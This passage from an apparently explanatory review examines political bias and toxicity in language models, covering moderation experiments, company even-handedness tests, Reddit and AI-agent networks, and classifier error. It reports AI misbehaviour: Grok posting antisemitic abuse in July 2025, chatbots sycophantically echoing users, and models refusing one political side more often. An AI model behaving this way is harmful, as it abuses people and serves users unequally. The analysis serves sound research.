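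Refusals distorted another average in the British election study. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people to guess whether posts were written by people or models. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some requests for right-wing posts about an MP, but none for left-wing ones. Because refusals are easy to recognise as machine-written, they made the models' right-wing output seem less human on average, even if the posts the models actually wrote were just as convincing.

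### Which insults count as abuse

In moderation tests, a model has to recognise hostile text rather than write it. In an early test, as summarised by Reuter and Schulze, David Rozado, who had also tested ChatGPT's political views, combined groups such as "Democrats", "women" and "the rich" with insulting adjectives and ran the sentences through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter flagged over 80 per cent of the sentences about disabled, Black and gay people, and under 20 per cent of those about Republicans and wealthy people.

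That contrast doesn't show a bias against Republicans, because many hate-speech policies deliberately protect race or disability more than party membership. The relevant comparison is between Republicans and Democrats, and the summary gives no figure for Democrats. The test also dates from 2023, so it describes an old filter.

A model's judgement can depend on the offender's politics as well as the victim's. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite work by Huff and Lucas in which models were more likely to call a hypothetical incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing.

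Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, varied the moderator's persona and kept the posts the same. They had each model take the Political Compass quiz as each of 200,000 synthetic personas, then selected 400 personas with extreme results for each model to use when judging the posts. Any difference between the judgements of left-wing and right-wing personas therefore had to come from the persona.

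On 10,000 general posts, some hateful and some not, the personas hardly changed accuracy. For the three text-only models, average accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points higher with personas than without. But the personas differed in how strict they were. With Llama 3.1 70B, personas from the libertarian left flagged 36.7 per cent of posts, and those from the authoritarian right flagged 31.5 per cent. For every 10,000 posts, the libertarian-left personas caught roughly 210 more hateful posts and raised roughly 310 more false alarms, which nearly cancel out in a measure of accuracy.

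The researchers then tested the models on 688 Reddit posts that human raters had labelled as hateful towards a political group. The table shows the share of posts that the models flagged, with left-wing personas first and right-wing personas second. An odds ratio above 1 means that the left-wing personas flagged more posts.

| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 8B | Odds ratio | Qwen2.5 32B | Odds ratio | Llama 3.1 70B | Odds ratio |
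|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% / 47.9% | 2.14 | 54.0% / 37.3% | 1.98 | 69.6% / 51.0% | 2.19 |
| Communists | 65.0% / 43.0% | 2.47 | 51.1% / 39.0% | 1.63 | 68.8% / 55.0% | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 54.8% / 41.5% | 1.71 | 49.8% / 44.4% | 1.24 | 64.9% / 49.0% | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% / 42.0% | 2.12 | 48.4% / 35.1% | 1.74 | 61.2% / 41.4% | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% / 42.5% | 1.76 | 44.1% / 50.4% | 0.78 | 63.1% / 75.9% | 0.54 |
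| Republicans | 51.2% / 40.6% | 1.54 | 45.1% / 51.4% | 0.78 | 55.5% / 68.0% | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 56.2% / 42.0% | 1.77 | 43.4% / 50.9% | 0.74 | 53.9% / 61.6% | 0.73 |

With Llama 3.1 70B, the left-wing personas flagged 61.2 per cent of the attacks on left-wingers and missed 38.8 per cent, so their odds of flagging a post were 0.612 / 0.388 = 1.58. The right-wing personas flagged 41.4 per cent, so their odds were 0.414 / 0.586 = 0.71. The odds ratio is 1.58 / 0.71, or about 2.23. The proportion of posts flagged was about 1.5 times as high for the left-wing personas.

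In the two larger models, each side flagged attacks on itself more readily than the other side did. In the smallest, the left-wing personas were stricter about everything. These two patterns can occur together, but they can be roughly separated using the published odds ratios. If g is how much stricter the left-wing personas are in general, and d is how much extra either side does to defend itself, the odds ratio is about g × d for attacks on the left and g / d for attacks on the right. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios for each side's targets gives g = 1.88 and d = 1.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, g = 1.11 and d = 1.46 for Qwen, and g = 1.12 and d = 1.81 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even the smallest model therefore shows slight partisan defence, and in the largest this effect outweighs the general difference in strictness.

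Civelli and colleagues suggest that partisan defence grows with model size, but they tested two sizes of Llama and one of Qwen, which aren't enough to establish that. Disagreement did become very common in the largest model, where at least one persona dissented on 96 per cent of the political posts, compared with 42 per cent of the general ones.

Comparing a persona's results across target parties is less reliable than comparing different personas' results for the same party. The right-wing personas of Llama 3.1 70B flagged 68.0 per cent of attacks on Republicans and 49.0 per cent of attacks on Democrats, a wider gap than for the left-wing personas. But these were different posts, and the ones about Republicans may have been more blatant. The human labels may also have been uneven. Rewriting every post with the parties swapped would have addressed most of these problems.

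A platform is unlikely to tell its moderation model to be a political extremist, and the published figures for the political posts don't include a model without a persona. The experiment therefore shows how far a prompt can shift a model, but not how biased the model is by default. The shift was much larger than the one- or two-point difference that Feng and colleagues mostly found between hate detectors trained on left-leaning and right-leaning text, though the two teams used different posts.

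### Companies' tests of even-handedness

Late in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published their own tests of political bias. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that, a month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had said GPT-5 showed less political bias in its testing than any of its previous models. Phan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's evaluation scored replies individually rather than comparing paired ones.

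Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include writing persuasive essays and funny stories and assessing evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on even-handedness (whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence), acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals.

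In May 2026, Phan and colleagues ran the same public set of paired requests on newer models. The table gives the even-handedness scores from both tests.

| Developer | Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | |
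| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82% |

A fifth commercial model in the 2026 test also scored 90 per cent. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family, so the newer column no longer covers every company's latest models. Anthropic still includes a section on political even-handedness in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, including the one for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026.

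xAI's score fell from 96 to 53 per cent, but the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its public system prompt and used Claude as the grader, while Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5. These differences seem unlikely to explain a 43-point drop, since OpenAI's and Google's scores changed much less. Grok 4.3 may treat the two sides less equally than Grok 4 did, but confirming this would require running both versions in the same test.

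Anthropic designed the test, trained one of the models to do well on what it measures, and used that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. It published the prompts and checked the grading against GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of pairs. People agreed with each other on 85 per cent in a similar exercise. However, graders agree more often by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent of them.

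The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one looked helpful and neutral but evaded the user's request.

Outright refusals explain only part of Llama 4's low score. It refused 9 per cent of the time. If that is a share of replies, refusals would affect only 18 per cent of the pairs even if each fell in a different pair, but 34 per cent failed. In the remaining failed pairs, the model must have answered both sides but given one a worse answer. Anthropic combined both sides in each model's refusal rate, so it is unclear which side was refused more often.

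None of the three criteria measures toxicity. A model could write two essays of equal length and quality but sneer at the opposing voters in only one, and a grader checking for depth and evidence might pass the pair. A model that insulted both parties equally could also pass, and rightly, because it treated them evenly. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on written character traits that include not producing rhetoric that might "sow division". This training may well reduce partisan abuse, but the even-handedness score wouldn't show whether it had.

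### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to measure the slant that such a test can miss. They chose 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. This comparison comes close to testing hostility towards a target. But the researchers treat Christianity as right-wing and Islam as left-wing, and the model may have been protecting a religious minority without favouring a political side.

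A second model judged the replies in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, it compared the two replies in each pair, looking for 38 kinds of slanted writing, such as adding caveats to only one side's case. For Helpfulness Consistency, it scored each reply separately, and the researchers averaged the scores. The name Helpfulness Consistency is misleading, because a model that helps the left fully and the right not at all would get 50 per cent, the same as a model that half-helps everybody.

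Commercial models did poorly on Sentiment Consistency, the stricter standard. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for even-handedness. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 per cent. These models usually help both sides, but the judge found differences in tone and framing in many pairs.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small downloadable model, on about 1,000 prompts. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each reply. On half the prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. On the other half, it was

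reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores prevents a model from scoring well by refusing to answer. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a refusal could get 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, for a product of 0. Adding the scores would give the refusal 1, the same as a fully helpful but completely one-sided answer.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
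| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |

The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on all three measures. The even-handedness result is useful because the researchers hadn't trained the model on those prompts, but the test isn't entirely independent, since it rewards much the same willingness to help both sides as the training did. The model is less likely to have merely learned one judge's preferences because Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards during training and a different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results.

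Instructions alone were less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about the same amount. The instructions apparently made the models more cautious with everyone.

The training's standard of balance came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer for each topic. The reward was highest for a reply midway between the two. If Gemini wrote measured left-wing answers and angry right-wing ones, the midpoint would be off-centre and the trained model would learn it as neutral. Phan and colleagues compared the quality of such answers from several models before choosing Gemini's, but did not test any written by people.

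## Observations of language models in public use

In most of the tests so far, including the simulations of X and Voat users, researchers wrote the prompts. In public use, people decide what to ask for, and companies add instructions that users may never see. Observing public use can show what language models contribute to real political discussion, but causes are harder to identify. In Hu and colleagues' chat logs, for example, users' requests could explain the models' bias towards ingroups.

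### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Wang and colleagues collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, and compared the three months before the release with the three months after it. They then made the same comparison for the previous year, when ChatGPT didn't exist, and subtracted the result:

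effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

The subtraction removes any change that happens every winter. If people always argue less after Christmas, for example, the previous year shows that too.

The researchers' slant score, based on phrases from congressional speeches in 2021, ran from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). "Gun violence" counted as Democratic and "gas prices" as Republican. The researchers labelled commenters liberal, neutral or conservative by averaging the slant of their comments from June to the start of December 2021. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments with ratings collected by Jigsaw, and hostility by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate".

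Relative to the previous year, liberals' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after the release, and conservatives' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Toxicity fell by 0.0022 among liberals and 0.0017 among conservatives.

Wang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever they are answering. In their account, someone who asks ChatGPT to help with a reply gets a polite reply that sides with the original post. This reinforces the shared position if the post came from an ally and softens the disagreement if it came from an opponent. The reinforcing effect was larger in their data.

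### Did the two sides move apart?

The published estimates also show how slant changed within each year. The table gives the average slant of the same authors' comments relative to autumn 2021, where positive numbers mean more conservative.

| Authors | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

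The last two columns show results from before and after ChatGPT came out, and they are almost the same. The reported effect comes from the previous year, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The most likely cause of that earlier movement is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The period used to label authors included all of autumn 2021 and ended on 1 December, almost exactly when the comparison year's "before" period ended and its "after" period began. Someone who mentioned gas prices once in October 2021 and otherwise used no partisan phrases would be labelled "conservative", and by January would seem to have moved to the centre without having changed their mind about anything.

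The falsification tests support this explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates to check whether liberals and conservatives had already been moving apart. With the date moved back a year, liberals appeared to become 0.0033 less liberal and conservatives 0.0030 less conservative. With the date moved back six months, the figures were 0.0036 and 0.0020, again towards the centre. They take this as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation. But a false date should produce an effect near zero, and these effects are about as large as the main result.

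Regression to the mean predicts both results, because with each false date the labelling period starts or ends in the middle of one of the years compared. It also explains why liberals' comments were less liberal in both autumn 2020 and autumn 2022 than in autumn 2021, since people looked unusually partisan only while the researchers were using their comments to label them. A third test used the midterm election of 8 November 2022 as the false date, and its whole comparison window fell inside the labelling period. The effects were much smaller, at 0.0009 for liberals and 0.0004 for conservatives, both in the liberal direction.

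The effect was about four times as large among people who rarely commented as among frequent commenters. Wang and colleagues think the infrequent commenters relied more on ChatGPT. However, a label based on a few comments is less reliable, so regression to the mean would affect these people most. Labelling people from comments written outside all four periods would show how much of the effect remains.

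The slant measure is also weak. When the researchers compared it with seven other classifiers of political text, the strongest correlation was about 0.03. At least half of all comments scored exactly zero. A liberal who attacked "voter ID laws" would have scored as conservative. Users labelled conservative wrote 3.5 million of the comments and users labelled liberal wrote 2.2 million, which is surprising for a forum widely regarded as left-leaning.

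### Did comments become politer because of ChatGPT?

The fall in hostility is more credible, because the researchers didn't use hostility to label anyone. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in winter 2022–23 and hardly changed the winter before. But this fall is small, about a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

The fall in toxicity is less certain. It meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance when every comment is weighted equally, but the evidence is stronger when the researchers average each author's comments by day. The fall is also small, at about 1 per cent of an average toxicity of 0.173. Wang and colleagues compare it to moving a typical comment down to the 20th percentile, but the median comment was already almost certainly harmless, with a score of only 0.003.

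The difference between liberals' and conservatives' declines in toxicity is well within the margin of error. Even if ChatGPT caused the declines, there is no sign that it changed the toxicity gap between the two groups.

Because there was only one release date, anything else that changed that winter could have had the same effect. Republicans in the House of Representatives spent early January 2023 fighting over who should be speaker, which gave forum users a different subject to argue about. The midterm campaign had also just ended, but the forum had been slightly less hostile during the campaign than in autumn 2021, so it wasn't simply recovering from an unusually angry autumn. The published falsification tests cover only slant, so they can't rule out other causes of the change in tone.

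The researchers also could not observe who used ChatGPT. They inferred it from four features of style: length, passive verbs, how predictable the text was to GPT-2, and the score from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5 per cent chance of being written by a human. Three of the four periods came before ChatGPT, so the detector must have rated many human comments as probably machine-written.

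The researchers then counted the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. They got similar results with cut-offs of 10 and 50 per cent, and they argue that random errors average out over millions of comments. But the detector's errors are unlikely to be random. The comments it flagged were longer, and a long comment has more room to repeat phrases from the post it answers, so it could appear to echo the post even if a person wrote every word. Checking whether comments in the same style already echoed posts before November 2022 would test this.

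The evidence that infrequent commenters adopted ChatGPT has the same problem as the evidence on slant. Comments by infrequent liberal commenters became 3.1 words longer relative to the previous year, but this was because they had become 3.2 words shorter the winter before. Within winter 2022–23 their length hardly changed, and the detector rated them as slightly more human than in the autumn. Regression to the mean could explain the earlier shortening too, because people who rarely comment get a political label only if they happen to use a partisan phrase, and they are more likely to do so in a long comment.

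Hostility also fell more among frequent commenters, whose style had changed least, and it fell even in comments classified as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms and people adapted. That may be right, but a cause unrelated to ChatGPT would produce the same pattern.

Their account also assumes that a chatbot echoes liberals and conservatives equally. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by reconstructing 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org and running nearly 150,000 controlled conversations. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Further training on different political text could largely remove or reverse the difference.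 If people use such models to write replies, left-leaning posts may get more agreement than right-leaning ones, though not necessarily more politeness.

### Chirper, a network of AI agents

Chirper is a social network similar to X, but AI agents run every account, so researchers don't have to guess which text came from a language model. The agents choose what to post, whom to follow and which posts to answer.

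*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers about 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers selected 168,591 posts that contained at least one of 253 political terms. They had GPT-4o mini label each post three times, in the role of a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and used the majority label. Two people settled the cases without a majority. In total, 42,627 posts were labelled liberal, 16,548 conservative and 7,106 moderate, and the rest were unrelated to politics. On a sample of 5,000 posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched these about 95 per cent of the time.

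Conservative posts had the highest average Perspective toxicity score, followed by liberal and then moderate posts. They scored 0.46 standard deviations above liberal posts and 0.80 above moderate ones. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random conservative post would score higher than a random liberal one about 63 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because toxicity scores are usually more lopsided than a bell curve. The gap is still much larger than the one Singh and colleagues found among people on X in 2024, where the Republican post was more toxic 50.7 per cent of the time.

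People wrote most of the Chirper agents' personalities, so greater toxicity among conservative agents does not prove that language models exaggerate conservative hostility. A user creates an agent by describing its identity, interests and character, and can only watch it after that. Someone who creates a "MAGA patriot" for fun may well ask for an angry one. If users did this more often with conservative characters than with liberal ones, the agents would show a toxicity gap even if the underlying model treated both sides equally.

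Agents' descriptions only partly determined what they posted. Over time, their posts became less like their descriptions and more like the posts of agents they were connected to. When the researchers trained a program to predict an agent's political side from its description alone, it was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the posts and leanings of connected agents raised this to 68 per cent. The dataset also includes 4,805 agents without any description. The researchers don't report a comparison of the toxicity of liberal and conservative posts by these agents, which would be the best available test of whether the gap comes from the model.

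It is also unclear which models produced the posts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* doesn't name any. Chirper's developers confirmed in May 2023 that the network ran on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023). *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that Chirper moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023 and then mainly used Claude 3.7. But posts written before May 2024 can't have come from Claude 3.7, because Anthropic didn't release it until February 2025.

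The change of model could matter a lot. Li, Yang and Zhao found that fewer than 1 per cent of accounts had posted anything toxic between April and June 2023. In the year-long dataset, 31 per cent of agents had, by the same classifier and threshold (0.5). The longer period gave each agent more chances to cross the threshold, and the later study kept only active agents, but the newer models may also have been more likely to produce toxic text. If more of the conservative agents were active after the switch, some of the apparent political gap would come from the difference between models.

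The statistical tests again treat posts as independent. Only 943 agents leaned conservative, compared with 7,185 that leaned liberal, so a few abusive conservative agents could have had a large effect on the conservative average. The labels may also contribute, because a model asked to find "moderate" posts may select posts for their mild tone, which would make the moderate group look polite by definition.

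In the same study, Chirper scored 0.78 on a measure of how one-sided agents were in whom they followed, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks. But 84 per cent of the agents in this analysis were liberal. If the measure runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single side, an agent that followed others at random would score about 0.69. Most of the apparent polarisation may therefore reflect the shortage of conservative agents.

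### Moltbook

Moltbook, a newer network for AI agents, is much larger. It claimed more than 1.6 million agents after its first week, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later counted over two million registered agents.

Political content there is also often hostile. *Form Without Function* (2026) sorted posts and comments into five risk levels and found that politics had the highest share labelled "toxic", at 35.6 per cent. Across all subjects, 27.6 per cent of items fell into the three harmful levels. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 44,000 posts that found a similar share, 27 per cent. These risk levels aren't Perspective scores, so the figures can't be compared with Chirper's.

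They also don't separate left from right, and doing so would require care. Ten accounts produced 20.5 per cent of all the harmful items in *Form Without Function*. If two or three such accounts favoured one party, that party's agents would look far more toxic than the other's. Averaging by account as well as by post would reveal this.

Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told WYSU that the stranger posts on Moltbook don't reflect true intent, and pointed to the internet text that chatbots learn from. His explanation is plausible, but the influence of that text is hard to separate from the effects of owners' instructions and other agents' posts. A single added instruction made a clear difference on Chirper, where researchers asked 500 agents whether they would repost something toxic they had written earlier. Agents first told to consider how a post could affect others'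 emotions were 43 per cent less willing. The study measured the agents' stated willingness, not what they posted afterwards.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to X users who mention it. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic abuse. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. It also wrote vulgar insults about politicians, including Poland's centrist prime minister, Donald Tusk, and Turkey's conservative president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

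Reporters first focused on a line that xAI had added to Grok's published instructions a few days before the incident. The line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed it on the day of the incident.

xAI gave a fuller explanation on 12 July. It apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok with instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. According to the company, the underlying language model had not changed. Its engineers had tested the instructions by removing parts of them and had identified three that caused the behaviour. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to put engagement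 ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Musk had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

If xAI's account is accurate, the change in instructions can explain why the abuse started when it did, but pretraining data can't, because the data hadn't changed. The surrounding posts would also explain why the abuse was worse in some threads than in others, since a model told to match a post's tone will write more hostile replies to hostile posts. This resembles the echoing that Wang and colleagues propose for Reddit, except that Grok copied the hostility as well as the opinion.

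The pretraining data may still explain what Grok wrote. None of the three instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, yet Grok used a catchphrase that antisemites use when they point out Jewish surnames. It must have picked up the phrase in pretraining, in later training or from posts in its input. Instructions can make a model more likely to produce a kind of text that it can already write. The incident shows that the same model can go from mostly civil to openly hateful without any new training, but it doesn't show that training data are unimportant.

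xAI's explanation is also hard to check. The company had an interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could delete, because a fault in the model would have been more expensive to fix. Its tests were a real experiment, but it didn't publish enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

The incident provides no estimate of a toxicity gap because people shared the worst replies, some of which users had deliberately provoked, and nobody outside xAI knows how many ordinary replies Grok wrote in the same 16 hours. Grok's targets also don't divide neatly into left and right. To measure a gap, xAI could run the same model on the same threads with the old and new instructions, then swap the parties in each thread and repeat the test. That would show how much hostility came from the instructions, how much came from the surrounding posts, and whether either affected one side more.

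## Bias or data: separating the causes of a toxicity gap

People who call a language model politically biased may mean that it misrepresents the people it imitates, that it responds unequally to equal requests, or that readers notice a slant in what it writes. A toxicity gap can be evidence of one kind of bias and not another. Some of the gap may also come from real differences in how people write or from errors in the toxicity scores.

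### What "bias" can mean

Suppose 6 per cent of posts by party A's supporters and 5 per cent of posts by party B's are toxic. If a model's personas reproduce these rates exactly, the model is unbiased as an imitation of its human baseline.

Now suppose the same model helps people write emails. A woman who has mentioned volunteering for party A asks it to answer a neighbour's complaint about her fence. If the model applies what it has learned about party A's supporters, it is slightly more likely to write something rude for her than for a volunteer for party B. Its averages are accurate, but she gets worse service for the same request because of how other people in her party write. An assistant should treat its users equally, whereas a simulated election debate should be accurate, and the same output can't meet both standards when the parties' real rates of toxicity differ.

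Readers' perceptions are a separate matter. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a survey in which the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. The judges compared anonymised answers in pairs, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so a company's reputation is unlikely to have influenced them.

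On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The survey dates from the first half of 2025, so the ranking doesn't describe current models.

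An answer can seem slanted without being rude. An answer from one model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. It left out victims' families and deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Hall warned that readers may find an accurate answer slanted or a wrong one neutral.

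Perceptions of bias can also change while the model stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They first warned some participants that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

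Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a drop 28 per cent smaller. Supporters of both parties became more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them, although the two groups had heard opposite accusations about it. A reputation for bias can therefore make a model less persuasive whether or not the model is biased.

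### Dividing a gap into parts

Suppose a model imitates the supporters of parties A and B, who write toxic posts 6 and 5 per cent of the time, and its own rates are 10 and 6 per cent. The human gap is one percentage point and the model's is four, so the model reflects one point and adds three. The three points are the difference between its exaggeration of each side:

model's gap = human gap + (exaggeration of A − exaggeration of B)

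4 = 1 + (4 − 1)

The added points may still come from hostile portrayals of party A in the training data. Testing the base model would help to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If its toxicity rates were 9 and 6 per cent, two of the three added points would have been present before post-training, and post-training would have added the third.

All these rates depend on a classifier. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compares conservatives on Truth Social and Reddit. It defends the comparison in the usual way, arguing that it remains valid because one classifier scored everything and so any bias is shared. The table shows how different kinds of classifier error affect the invented example.

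| Classifier error | True rates for people (A / B) | True rates for the model (A / B) | Human gap | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% / 5% | 10% / 6% | 1 | 3 |
| Over-flags A by one point everywhere | 5% / 5% | 9% / 6% | 0 | 3 |
| Misses a sixth of B's toxic text everywhere | 6% / 6% | 10% / 7.2% | 0 | 2.8 |
| Over-flags A by one point in people's posts and four in the model's | 5% / 5% | 6% / 6% | 0 | 0 |

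If the classifier over-flags party A by the same amount in both sets of text, the gap between the parties in the human text is an artefact of the classifier, but the three points the model adds are real. The usual defence, that the error cancels, therefore holds when a researcher compares the model with people, but not when the researcher compares the parties with each other.

Even the comparison with people fails if the classifier makes more mistakes on the model's text than on people's text, as in the last row. This could happen because models caricature people. The simulated Twitter users in Nudo and colleagues' experiment overused hashtags such as #MAGA. A classifier that had learned to associate these hashtags with abuse would wrongly flag simulated Republicans more often than real ones.

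Refusals can also create a gap. Suppose the model would write toxic replies 10 per cent of the time for both parties if it answered every request. It refuses 4 in every 100 requests to speak for party B, all of which would have drawn toxic replies, and the researcher counts the refusals as civil. The measured rates are again 10 and 6 per cent. Without refusals, the model exaggerates party B's toxicity by five points and party A's by four, which cancels the human gap, so the whole four-point gap comes from refusals. A researcher who reported only the toxicity rates would wrongly conclude that the model caricatures party A.

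### How raters' beliefs affect the scores

Classifiers learn from people's ratings, so the raters' politics may affect the scores. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

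More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). Other beliefs correlated more strongly with the ratings. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (−0.51), and those with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (0.25).

A classifier trained mostly on liberals' ratings would probably give higher toxicity scores to racist remarks and lower ones to swearing than one trained on conservatives' ratings. Which party looked more toxic would depend on how often each party's supporters swear and make racist remarks. It is also easy to end up with a lopsided group of raters. Sap and colleagues recruited for political diversity, but 59 per cent of their participants were liberal and only 29 per cent conservative.

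None of the 15 posts insulted a party, so the experiment can't show how partisans rate abuse of their own side. Partisans may disagree less than they expect, at least about extreme cases. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Solomon, Hall and colleagues, *Illusory interparty disagreement*. According to its subtitle, partisans agree on what hate speech to censor "but do not know it".

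Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with ratings of 571 posts by 173 people. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in them. The opposite result would be more likely if Perspective simply reflected liberal raters' views. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot study. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's scores matched neither group's ratings well. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can't trace such patterns to the people who labelled the data.

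Perspective also gave too much weight to swearing in a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues. Of the comments that it scored high for toxicity and participants scored low, 82 per cent contained profanity. Of those that it scored low and participants scored high, 39 per cent were attacks on identity groups and 17 per cent were political attacks, such as a post gloating that Trump was getting closer to prison. This error would make a party look too toxic if its supporters swear casually, and too civil if they attack opponents without swearing.

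### Do classifiers treat left and right alike?

A direct test would give a classifier pairs of insults that differ only in the party they name, and have supporters of both parties rate the same texts. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Perspective. The closest equivalent is Törnberg and Chueri's check of GPT-4.1, which they used to rate politicians' tweets for incivility. Human coders rated 1,195 of the tweets without seeing the model's ratings. The table shows the model's errors as a percentage of each party family's tweets.

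| Party family | Tweets | Wrongly rated as severe | Severe but missed | Net undercount (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist and radical right | 141 | 6.4% | 13.5% | 7.1 |
| Radical left | 89 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 7.9 |
| Social democrats | 305 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 6.9 |
| Conservatives | 304 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

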